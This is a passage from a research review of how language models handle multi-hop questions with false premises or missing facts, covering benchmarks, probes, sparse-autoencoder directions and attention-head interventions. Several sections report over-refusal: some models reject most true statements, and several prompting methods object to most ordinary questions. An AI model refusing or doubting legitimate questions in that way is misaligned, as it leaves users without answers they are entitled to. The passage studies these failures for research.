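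Researchers also train small models differently from large ones. Most symbolic studies train a model to predict only the answer, whereas ordinary pretraining trains it to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two methods in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. After "Mira's teacher's", a model trained on every token has to predict a word such as "employer" or "birthplace". Predicting that word can interfere with finding Omar at the same position.

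On Zhang and Chen's artificial language, a standard transformer, an ordinary looped model and DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2% on questions about unpractised entities, whether they were trained only on answers or on every token. Zhang and Chen then built new looped models that pass the bridge to the second loop as an embedding. The new design that did best with every-token training peaked at 78% on average under that training, then declined, with runs ending anywhere from 14% to 86%. When trained only on answers, the same design ended at 96% to 100% in all six runs. The decline under every-token training occurred in the second hop, although the model could still recall both facts.

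These models had about 3.4 million parameters and were trained for 3,000 passes over a small dataset, so large models may not lose the ability in the same way. The result still makes the looped models' best scores weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because most of those scores come from an easier kind of training.

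## Do models check that the steps fit together?

Some questions have a false premise that can be detected only after the first step is answered. An example is "Which Iranian won the men's 125 kg freestyle wrestling gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag?" Nemati first carried the flag in Rio de Janeiro in 2016, and no Iranian won the 125 kg event there. Iran's only freestyle gold in Rio went to Hassan Yazdani, who wrestled at 74 kg.

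Changing "125 kg" to "74 kg" makes the question answerable, and the answer is Yazdani. A model that checks whether the facts fit together should name him only for 74 kg, while one that follows the chain to Rio and then retrieves the closest match may name him for either weight.

Strong evidence of silent checking would require three results. First, the model would have to show, by answering one-hop questions, that it knows when Nemati first carried the flag, which class Yazdani won and who won the 125 kg gold. Second, it would have to reject the 125 kg question and answer the 74 kg one without writing any steps. Third, disabling some internal component would have to stop the model from rejecting the 125 kg question without changing its answer to the 74 kg one.

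The one-hop questions are needed to check whether the model rejects a question out of ignorance, and the 74 kg version to check whether it rejects everything. The last test is needed because a model could also abstain when its second lookup finds nothing, without comparing any facts. With the component removed, the model should still say "I don't know" about people who never appeared in its training text. If it doesn't, the component may produce every kind of abstention.

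### MultiHoax

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 multi-hop false-premise questions, including the one about Nemati. The questions cover seven countries (China, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, the UK and the US) and ten subjects, with ten questions for each pairing of country and subject. Each question has three plausible wrong options and "I do not know", which is always the correct choice. For the wrestling question, the wrong options are Yazdani and two other Iranian gold medallists.

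The six models had to reply with only the number of an option, so they could not write out their steps. When a model chose "I do not know", the researchers asked whether this was because it lacked the knowledge or because the question contained false information.

| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Then chose "false information" | Both, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% | about 11% |
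| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% | about 8% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% | about 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 3% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% | under 1% |

The last column multiplies the two percentages. It is an estimate because Shafiei and colleagues don't say what the second percentage is a share of. The second percentage is higher than the first for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it is probably a share of the "I do not know" answers.

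A model choosing at random would answer "I do not know" 25% of the time. Four of the six models chose it less often than that, so they favoured a specific answer even when none was right. Claude did much better, but when asked why it chose "I do not know", it usually chose missing knowledge as the reason.

The follow-up question is a weak test, whether a model gets it right or wrong. A model can choose "false information" without being able to say what is false. Every model scored far below the 50% that random choice between the two reasons would give, which may reflect a tendency to blame missing knowledge or to pick the first reason listed. The reason a model gives after answering may also have little to do with how it reached the answer.

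A model that picks a wrong option may still have noticed the problem. The test has no option for "nobody did", and "I do not know" is an odd reply from a model that knows nobody fits the description.

A more serious problem is that Shafiei and colleagues didn't test whether the models knew the individual facts. If a model doesn't know Yazdani's weight class, it has nothing to check his name against, so naming him shows missing knowledge rather than a failure to check. Abstaining is also the correct answer to all 700 questions, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. Claude's lead could therefore come from better checking or from a greater tendency to abstain.

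The way the questions were written may also have affected Claude's score. A related model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, extracted facts from Wikipedia pages and drafted the questions, which a human reviewer then selected and edited. Related models probably share knowledge and gaps, so this could have raised or lowered the score. A second reviewer confirmed a falsehood in 576 of the 700 questions, found none in 67 and couldn't tell in 57. The team then revised the other 124.

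### Where the falsehood sits in the chain

The table shows how often each model chose "I do not know", by type of reasoning.

| Type (share of questions) | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (8%) | 59.3% | 37.3% | 27.1% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| Geographical (14%) | 43.9% | 36.7% | 23.5% | 22.4% | 17.3% | 8.2% |
| Temporal (17%) | 43.7% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
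| Named entity (25%) | 44.5% | 28.3% | 19.1% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Intersection (36%) | 46.6% | 27.1% | 22.7% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 3.6% |

Only the geographical, temporal and named-entity questions involve a bridge entity, and they make up 56% of the dataset. Intersection questions ask for something that meets two conditions, and comparison questions ask which of two things fits a description. Claude does best on comparison questions, which are the rarest type.

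How often Claude abstained depended more on the kind of falsehood than on the kind of reasoning. It abstained on 78% of questions about things that cannot exist, but these are only about 2% of the dataset. The rate was 40% to 48% for questions about events that never happened, properties that something doesn't have, and facts applied outside their proper scope.

Even among the bridge questions, models don't always have to combine facts to find the falsehood. In one example that the researchers gave the drafting model, the question is who was president of Iran in the year that Ehsan Rouzbahani won an Olympic bronze medal in Tokyo. He never competed there, and that fact alone is enough to reject the question. The wrestling question is harder, because each half is reasonable until the model connects the event to the year. Even so, a model could reject it from the fact that no Iranian has ever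 won that weight class, without working out which Olympics the question refers to.

The published scores don't separate these cases, so we can't tell from them how often a model detects a conflict between steps. They are also for models from February 2025, and current models may do much better.

Differences in scores between countries and subjects are little evidence of whether models check their steps. The average score was 17% for questions about the US and 23% to 25% for the other countries. Shafiei and colleagues report the highest accuracy in science and technology, but that depends on a score of 43.0% for DeepSeek, which got no more than 7.2% on any other subject. The 43.0% is probably a misprint for 4.3%, which would fit DeepSeek's overall score of 5% and make sport the easiest subject.

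### Asking directly whether a premise is false

*Syn-QA2* (Daswani, Sawant and Kim, 2024), an older dataset, pairs each question that contains a false assumption with a true version, which MultiHoax lacks. It has 647 pairs of multi-hop questions and 1,165 pairs of one-hop questions, and the two questions in each pair differ in a single name. The researchers made the multi-hop pairs by taking questions from an existing dataset, HotpotQA, and replacing a name with a similar one, such as one American public health official with another.

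They then asked models directly whether each question contained a false assumption, yes or no. The table gives accuracy when the prompt included four worked examples. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

| Model | One-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 50% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 49% | 48% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 14% |

Llama 2's score shows why the pairs are useful. It labelled nearly every question as containing a false assumption, whether or not there was one, so a similar habit could have looked like excellent checking on MultiHoax. GPT-4 scored 67%, which is better than chance, but not by much. A model would get the same score if it identified the kind of question correctly a third of the time and guessed otherwise.

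Missing facts probably explain some of the errors. When the researchers gave GPT-4 search results for a sample of 120 pairs, it scored 76% on multi-hop questions. They didn't test whether the models knew the facts beforehand, so we can't count all the remaining errors as failures to check. Shafiei and colleagues criticise this way of making questions because swapping a name can produce a claim that nobody can verify, rather than one that is clearly false. Daswani and colleagues cut 893 candidate pairs to 647 by removing unsuitable questions by hand.

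The researchers also had two models answer some of the questions normally and judged whether the answers were acceptable. They were surprised that models were better at giving acceptable answers than at detecting false assumptions. This was true of GPT-4 on one-hop questions (89% against 60%) but not on multi-hop questions (66% against 67%). The normal answers to multi-hop questions came from a sample of only 100 questions, half of which had false assumptions.

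A yes-or-no question about the premise also prompts the model to look for a problem. A model could pass this test and still not check the premise when someone only asks it for a name.

### Rejecting true premises as well

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested how well newer models separate true premises from false ones. They gave the models 300 true and 300 false premises from the one-hop questions in Syn-QA2 and asked for a single word, "true" or "false". These are the results when the models had no supporting documents.

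| Model | False statements rejected | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98% | 9% |

Gemma rejects more of the false statements than any other model tested, but it also rejects 91% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues think that models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. If so, many of these errors come from missing knowledge.

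Gemini accepts 74% of true statements and only 8% of false ones, so it can often judge a single fact without writing any steps. To check a chain of steps silently, a model would need at least that ability. It would also have to work out for itself which statement to judge, because the wrestling question doesn't include the statement that an Iranian won the 125 kg gold in 2016.

Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to make models object to false premises when writing full answers. The table covers Gemini 3 Flash on cancer questions, again without documents. A response got the top score if it clearly corrected a false premise, or if it answered an ordinary question without raising doubts about it.

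| Method | Top score, false premise | Top score, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |
| Instruction to look for errors first | 54% | 55% |
| Separate yes-or-no check first | 92% | 5% |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% |

The methods that caught the most false premises also objected to most of the ordinary questions. The exception is the prompt tuned on both kinds of question, which caught many more false premises than direct answering did and lost little on ordinary questions. This is better evidence that the model can tell the two kinds apart, but it wrote full responses, so it may not have been checking silently.

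Wang and colleagues estimate from 100 real user questions that about 13% contain a false premise. With scores from 1 to 5, they weight the average scores on the two kinds of question accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × (false-premise score) + 0.87 × (ordinary score)

Applied to the results in the table, this formula gives direct answering 4.63 out of 5 and the separate check 1.66. The prompt tuned on both kinds gets 4.65, practically the same as direct answering. A model that never checks can still do well overall when most premises are true, so ordinary use may give developers little reason to make models check.

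These experiments don't cover chains of facts. Wang and colleagues used only the one-hop part of Syn-QA2 and excluded MultiHoax, because they needed ordinary questions as well as false-premise ones.

### Replacing a step with the model's own answer

In an earlier paper, *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's separate answers agree. For example, if a model says the best film of 2022 was *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, it should give the same running time whether the question asks about "the best film of 2022" or names the film. They call this compositional consistency.

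The experiments used arithmetic and the translation of questions about US geography into a formal query language. In the arithmetic test, a model might be asked for (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), then separately for 2 × 3, which it answers with 6. The researchers would then ask for 6 + (6 / 2) and compare the answer with the one the model gave for the full expression. The actual expressions had up to five levels of nesting and numbers up to 999.

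The best models, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3, were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on queries. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model had answered the replaced part correctly when asked it separately, so it could work out that intermediate result. But the original expression takes more work than the shortened one, and an ordinary mistake in the longer calculation would also make the two answers differ. We therefore can't tell from these failures whether a check was missing.

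Passing the test wouldn't show that a model checks its steps either, because a model that combines them without checking would also pass. Chen and colleagues' scoring also required the intermediate answer to be true, unlike Yang and colleagues' consistency score. If a model names Michael Jackson as the singer of "Superstition" and answers both versions of the question with his mother's name, Chen and colleagues would count it as inconsistent, even though its answers agree with each other.

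The second failure in the title is about whether models can predict their own output. The GPT-3 version picked its own continuation of a Wikipedia passage from five options 26% to 31% of the time, when guessing would get 20%. GPT-4 did so about 60% of the time in one test with everyday dialogue.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) builds on this work with ways to measure a model's inconsistencies and repair them automatically. It doesn't repeat the replacement test, and no known study has run that test on chains of facts with current models.

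### When the model knows the true fact

One-hop experiments show more clearly whether a model lacks a fact or knows it but fails to object. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) first asked Llama 2 models for facts about films and prizes and kept only the facts the models got right. They then changed one detail and wrote a question that assumed the change was true. For example, Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the altered question was why he won the prize in 1920.

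The 13B model had answered every direct question about the films correctly, but it got only 24% of the false-premise versions right. On false-premise questions about prizes, it got 5%. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop. However, the scoring is harsh because a response passed only if it contained the true detail. For example, "He did not win it in 1920" would fail unless the model also mentioned 1921.

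The researchers then looked for the cause in the attention heads, the units within each attention layer that move information between positions. They ran each question once as written and once with a placeholder in place of the false detail. They then reran the original question with one head's output taken from the placeholder run and everything else in attention held fixed. To measure the effect, they added a sentence asking for the true fact and recorded how the prediction changed.

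A few heads, mostly in the first half of the layers, had a much larger effect than the rest. The researchers set the output of these heads (5 in the 7B model and 15 to 20 in the 13B model) to zero at the position of the false detail.

| Model and subject | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, films | 47% | 78% |
| 7B, prizes | 14% | 39% |
| 13B, films | 24% | 59% |
| 13B, prizes | 5% | 24% |

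Silencing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on the film questions. Silencing the targeted heads made models correct more false premises, whereas silencing a checking component should make them correct fewer. The extra corrections don't show that the heads were suppressing a check, because silencing them weakens the influence of "1920", and the stored date may then determine the answer without any comparison between the two.

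Another measurement by Yuan and colleagues looks more like evidence of checking. In the middle layers, the words that most influenced the prediction shifted from the false detail to the subject of the question, which they interpret as the model validating its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the added sentence requires a fact about the subject, and the model has to use the subject's name to retrieve it.

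They also report that the 13B model was more uncertain when it answered a false-premise question incorrectly. Their best measure of uncertainty groups correct answers together and counts each incorrect answer separately. It therefore requires the researchers to know which answers are right, and can't show that the model itself had detected a problem.

Wang and colleagues silenced the reported heads in newer models and found almost no change. On the cancer questions, the share of false-premise responses with the lowest score went from 94% to 95% for Llama 3 8B and from 95% to 97% for Qwen2.5 7B. This is a weak test of the original finding because they appear to have used the head positions reported for Llama 2, and a head in the same position may not have the same function in a separately trained model.

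### Looking for a checking component

The closest thing to a checking component found so far comes from written arithmetic. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studies how small open models detect errors in worked solutions. It identifies attention heads, called consistency heads, that respond strongly when the digits of a calculated result match, or fail to match, the final answer. Patching a few of these heads made four models better at detecting errors that appear in both the calculated result and the final answer.

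Here particular attention heads are sensitive to whether two numbers agree, and changing those heads changes how well the model detects errors. But both numbers are in the text, whereas "2016" in the wrestling question exists only as an internal state. It is unknown whether similar heads can compare such a state with the rest of a question.

No known study isolates a checking mechanism in silent multi-hop answers. The bridge swaps on Anthropic's models are some evidence against one, but a model might handle a false premise in the question differently from a conflict that researchers create in its internal states.

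*HopRefusalBench* (2026) has a question design that would help researchers study silent checking. Each question has a false premise at a chosen hop, with valid hops before it, and the benchmark records which assumption should cause the refusal. But it tests agents that can search for information, so a refusal may depend on what they retrieve. Researchers would have to give such questions to a model without search, add a true version of each question, and test each fact separately.

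If the model rejected only the false versions, researchers could use activation patching to look for the cause. In the wrestling example, they could copy internal states from the run on the 74 kg question into the run on the 125 kg question, one component at a time, and see which copies changed the rejection to "Yazdani". Some copies would do this only because they carried over the weight class. If copying a component's state removed the rejection while the model still represented the question as being about 125 kg, that component would be doing the checking.

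## Can a model tell that it lacks a fact?

Checking facts against one another can't help a model that never learned the name of Stevie Wonder's mother. To decline to answer, it would need some internal signal that the fact is missing. Researchers have found a strong signal like this for unfamiliar names, but the evidence is weaker for missing facts about familiar names.

### Directions for known and unknown names

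Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Because each state uses only a few, a direction often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, classed it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then recorded which directions were active at the last token of each name and gave each direction a score:

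score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

For directions that mark unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. To find a direction that worked for all four types of entity, they chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, and on the film title "20 Angry Men". It was also more active on songs released after the model's training data ended, so it responds to more than misspellings and invented names.

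To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added them to the residual stream:

new x = x + α × d

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength. They did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

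The added vector was about twice as long as the state itself, so these results come from conditions the model wouldn't normally encounter. Another test avoids this problem. The researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply, which is good evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it declines to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

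Recognizing a name seems to influence how much the model retrieves about it, as well as whether the model declines to answer. Some attention heads in the later layers extract an entity's attributes and move them to the final position. These heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

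Researchers have also found this signal in other models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A probe that read the model's state before it began to answer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC, the usual measure for such results, is the probability that a detector ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Simple measures of how concentrated the MLP activity was, which need no training, separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00.

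*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can also predict whether an entity appeared in a model's training text. The classifier did worst on a set of questions linking people to locations, possibly because more of the invented names in that set actually appeared in the training text.

### A default towards declining

The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how the model responds to unfamiliar names. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a record of him.

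They explain the difference by proposing that the model declines to answer by default. The chat format activates features that promote an apology, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen the apology features. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress both groups, which lets it answer. For example, when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it says basketball.

Activating the known-entity features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, although a similar intervention worked in Gemma. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the normal activations, and the researchers think they have found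 only part of the mechanism.

This default can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name activated some of the known-entity features, although less strongly than Jordan's did, and these held back the features for declining. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features enough, the model declined. This is a single case, but it shows how recognising a name can lead to a made-up answer.

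### Knowing the name but not the fact

The Karpathy problem could arise often, because models can recall some facts but not others about many entities. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, collected facts about 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of them (51%), Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact and failed to recall at least one other. A signal that only indicates whether the model recognizes the entity will be wrong about some of these facts.

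The researchers therefore trained probes to predict whether the model could recall a particular fact, such as who directed *Inception*. The probes read the residual stream just before the answer. They were right 82% of the time for Gemma 2 2B, compared with a baseline of 51%, and 79% of the time for the older Pythia 12B, compared with a baseline of 67%.

These figures partly depend on an unusual definition of knowing. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 top predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. They counted it as forgotten if the reverse was true. A fact could therefore count as known even if the correct director ranked 400th and the model named somebody else. Predicting whether the model will give the right answer is probably harder.

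The probe's accuracy also depended on the rest of the prompt. It fell to 76% when a question came before the sentence, and to 65% when the prompt first stated other facts about the same entity. An unrelated sentence about a cat had little effect.

Two other studies tried to predict wrong answers directly. In one, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in a Gemma chat model that separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, after excluding questions the model declined. In ordinary text, this direction is active on phrases about things nobody has disclosed or established, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, so it seems to represent something like "unknown" in general.

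Brzezinka found that the Polish models' ability to recognise a name and their knowledge of facts about it improved at different rates. Even the smallest model's internal states separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict grading there was no athlete among the 42 famous ones for whom it answered correctly every time. The largest model did so for 19. More lenient grading raised these counts to 6 and 33. Among the famous athletes, the best probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Brzezinka calls this figure only suggestive because the results varied so much between models and grading rules. In one case, the probe did no better than it might have with randomly shuffled labels.

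Whether a model can tell that it lacks a fact may also depend on the type of fact. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests models on invented subjects, so that any specific answer is a mistake. Models made up answers more often for relations that are close to linear, meaning that one fixed matrix and an offset can turn the representation of a subject into that of the answer. The paper suggests that such a rule can produce a plausible value for any subject and so make missing knowledge harder to detect. Shalev and colleagues' experiment with invented celebrities fits this idea, since the invented names still activated countries and their capitals.

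### What models report about their own knowledge

Even if a model has an internal signal for missing facts, asking the model may not reveal it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", it favoured "yes" even for entities it didn't know. Adding the entity directions shifted its answers as expected, but only slightly.

Models also seem to confuse what they know with what is well known. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models had to choose which of two entities they recognised better. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of models knew the names. Among entities that the model demonstrably knew, its ranking had a correlation of about zero with its own record. The models were reliable on the easiest distinction, almost always choosing a name they knew over a fictional one.

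Stated confidence contains slightly more information about specific facts. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) finds that models asked about obscure entities gave higher confidence ratings when they knew the particular fact, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. Across all questions, GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with the entity's fame (0.31) than with whether the model knew the fact (0.21). For Claude, the two correlations were almost equal, at about 0.38 and 0.39.

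### Errors that look like recall

Some wrong answers come from associations the model has learned. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination. They call a wrong answer an unassociated hallucination when the model has learned nothing about the subject, as when it says that an unfamiliar person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

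They separated the two by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Associated errors also resembled correct recall on measures not used to sort the errors. In associated errors, the vectors for the subject's name were about as long as in correct answers, whereas in unassociated errors they were about 5% shorter in the middle layers. By layer 25, the final-position states for correct answers and associated errors had spread out (average cosine similarity about 0.2). The states for unassociated errors stayed closer together (about 0.5), presumably because they contained little information about the particular subject.

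The researchers then tested how well several signals distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for each signal, with trained probes in the first three rows.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
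| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether its answer is true. Much of what the probes detect may just be how famous the subject is. Page views, shown in the last row, use no information from inside the model, but they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, and better than the subject-name probe in Mistral.

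Associated errors were also the minority, at 16% of Llama's mistakes. They were more common for famous subjects. In the group with the most page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. Most mistakes in that group were still the kind that is easier to detect. But the high detection scores come from tests that mixed famous and obscure subjects, and a detector that relies on fame would do worse on famous subjects alone.

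A wrong answer that is associated with the subject also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. The model might have stored Honolulu as Obama's birthplace and still answer Chicago because it associates Obama more strongly with Chicago. In that case, an accurate signal for missing knowledge should not activate.

The same overlap limits how well training can teach a model to decline questions it would get wrong. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. But it declined only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for such questions only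 to 33%.

### What token uncertainty detects

Token probabilities are another possible signal. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, separate two kinds of uncertainty in the raw scores behind those probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when several tokens have similar scores, as when a sentence could continue in many good ways. Epistemic uncertainty is high when even the leading tokens have low scores:

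epistemic uncertainty = K ÷ [(a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

Here a₁ to a_K are the K highest raw scores. The researchers treat a high score as evidence for a token, so low scores for every token suggest that the model has little evidence for any of them.

Three open models answered questions with no supporting document, with a correct one, and with one that an AI model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. The correct document improved the models' answers and made them more certain. The false document often made the models wrong but just as certain, or more so, even on questions they usually answered correctly without it. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B gave its top token a score of about 31 when asked who the US president was, and about 45 after the prompt claimed that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election.

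Token uncertainty therefore measures how strongly the weights and the prompt together support a continuation, so false text in the prompt can lower it. This problem differs from ignorance because the models had usually known the right answer.

When the models had no document, uncertainty was more useful. On TriviaQA, the average log probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81. The best probe for each model was hardly better, at 0.78 to 0.82. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, log probability reached only 0.55 to 0.60, while the best probes reached 0.73 to 0.79. This agrees with the results for associated errors, where the model has learned a false link that gives good support for the wrong answer.

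Zhou and colleagues read these states from answers the model had already written. Their probes could help flag an unreliable answer, but they don't show that the model could have detected the problem before answering.

### When the prompt lacks the answer

A fact can also be missing from a document that the model is supposed to use. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 to predict whether a short passage from SQuAD, a standard reading test, contains the answer to a question. On new SQuAD questions, the probes were about 90% accurate, and the best single direction from a sparse autoencoder was about 80% accurate.

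The researchers then applied the same detectors to other kinds of unanswerable question. The linear probe and the autoencoder directions both did well on equations with an undefined variable, such as a prompt that gives values for n and u but asks for n × t. The autoencoder directions did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The linear probe did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, though a few of the autoencoder directions did better. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead made some results considerably worse.

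These failures may partly depend on where the missing information would have to come from. A probe trained on SQuAD learns to recognise that a passage lacks the answer, and an equation with an undefined variable also lacks information in the prompt. A celebrity's age, however, has to come from the model's weights. This difference can't explain every failure, because the yes-or-no questions also rely on a passage. Heindrich and colleagues found directions in the model that worked well for the celebrity and yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. A model may therefore have separate signals for different kinds of unanswerable question, so that a probe for one doesn't detect the others.

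### A gap in the middle of a chain

A two-hop question names only the head entity. "Superstition" is famous, so we expect it to activate the features for known entities and weaken the model's default of declining to answer. But recognising the song doesn't show that the model knows who sang it, let alone who the singer's mother is. A multi-hop question may therefore produce the Karpathy failure more easily than a one-hop question, because the missing fact can be about someone the question doesn't name.

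This is an inference, since no known study tests it. Ferrando and colleagues measured their directions at names written in the prompt, and Tamoyan and colleagues left implicit multi-hop recall for future work. An unstated bridge might trigger the same recognition as a written name, or it might form too late for the layers that recognise names to process it, just as it can form too late for the second lookup.

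An experiment could use two-hop questions that start with a famous entity and pass through an obscure one, such as where a well-known film's sound editor was born. The model would first have to name the editor correctly and decline to answer when asked directly where that person was born. If it then answered the two-hop question with a specific city, the film's fame probably led it to answer despite lacking the fact. Researchers could also check whether the "unknown" direction became active once the editor's identity could be read from the model's internal states.

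The closest existing tests remove a link from documents. *NeoQA* (2025) uses generated news events, so models can't recall the answers. Models declined most readily when all the relevant information was missing. They had the most trouble when the documents contained the answer but not the bridge entity. In 70% to 91% of their errors on these questions, they answered as if nothing were missing. Some of those answers may have been decent guesses, because accuracy without documents was 54% on a sample of multi-hop questions with four options.

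*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) also accounts for what models already know. The researchers removed the document for the first hop, then asked about that fact separately to check whether the model had stored it. When it hadn't, accuracy on two-hop questions fell in every setting, as expected. Accuracy fell less on longer chains, and for some fine-tuned models it rose on four-hop questions. These models still answered correctly without a fact the chain required, when they should have declined. But neither study looked for an internal signal, so the models may have detected that the fact was missing and answered anyway.

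### Two wrong names for one mother

A model's ignorance is most likely to leave a readable signal when the question contains an unfamiliar name. When the second fact is missing, detection also depends on the wrong answer the model gives. Suppose a model finds Stevie Wonder as the bridge, has no information about his mother, and answers "Mary". His name would give no warning, because he is famous. But Cheang and colleagues found that the predictions behind unassociated errors were spread over many possible answers, and their example is a prompt asking for the name of somebody's father. "Mary" would probably have a low probability for the same reason, so a detector that reads the output could flag it.

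Suppose instead that the model answers "Syreeta", Wonder's first wife, who also recorded with him. Her name often appears with his, so the model could give this answer a high probability and compute it in nearly the same way as a correct one. Current probes would have little chance of detecting the error.

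## Why does it answer confidently when a fact is missing?

A model can register internally that a fact is missing and still give a specific answer. Researchers have proposed that the parts of the network that push towards answering outweigh those that push towards declining, that getting one step right makes the model more likely to make up the rest, and that training rewards guessing. These explanations can all be true, since any effect of training has to work through some internal mechanism. But the experiments on internal mechanisms and partial evidence mostly use documents supplied to the model, while the argument about training mainly concerns facts stored in the weights.

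### The margin between answering and declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before a model writes its first token. They listed 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin:

margin = raw score of the top answering token − raw score of the top declining token

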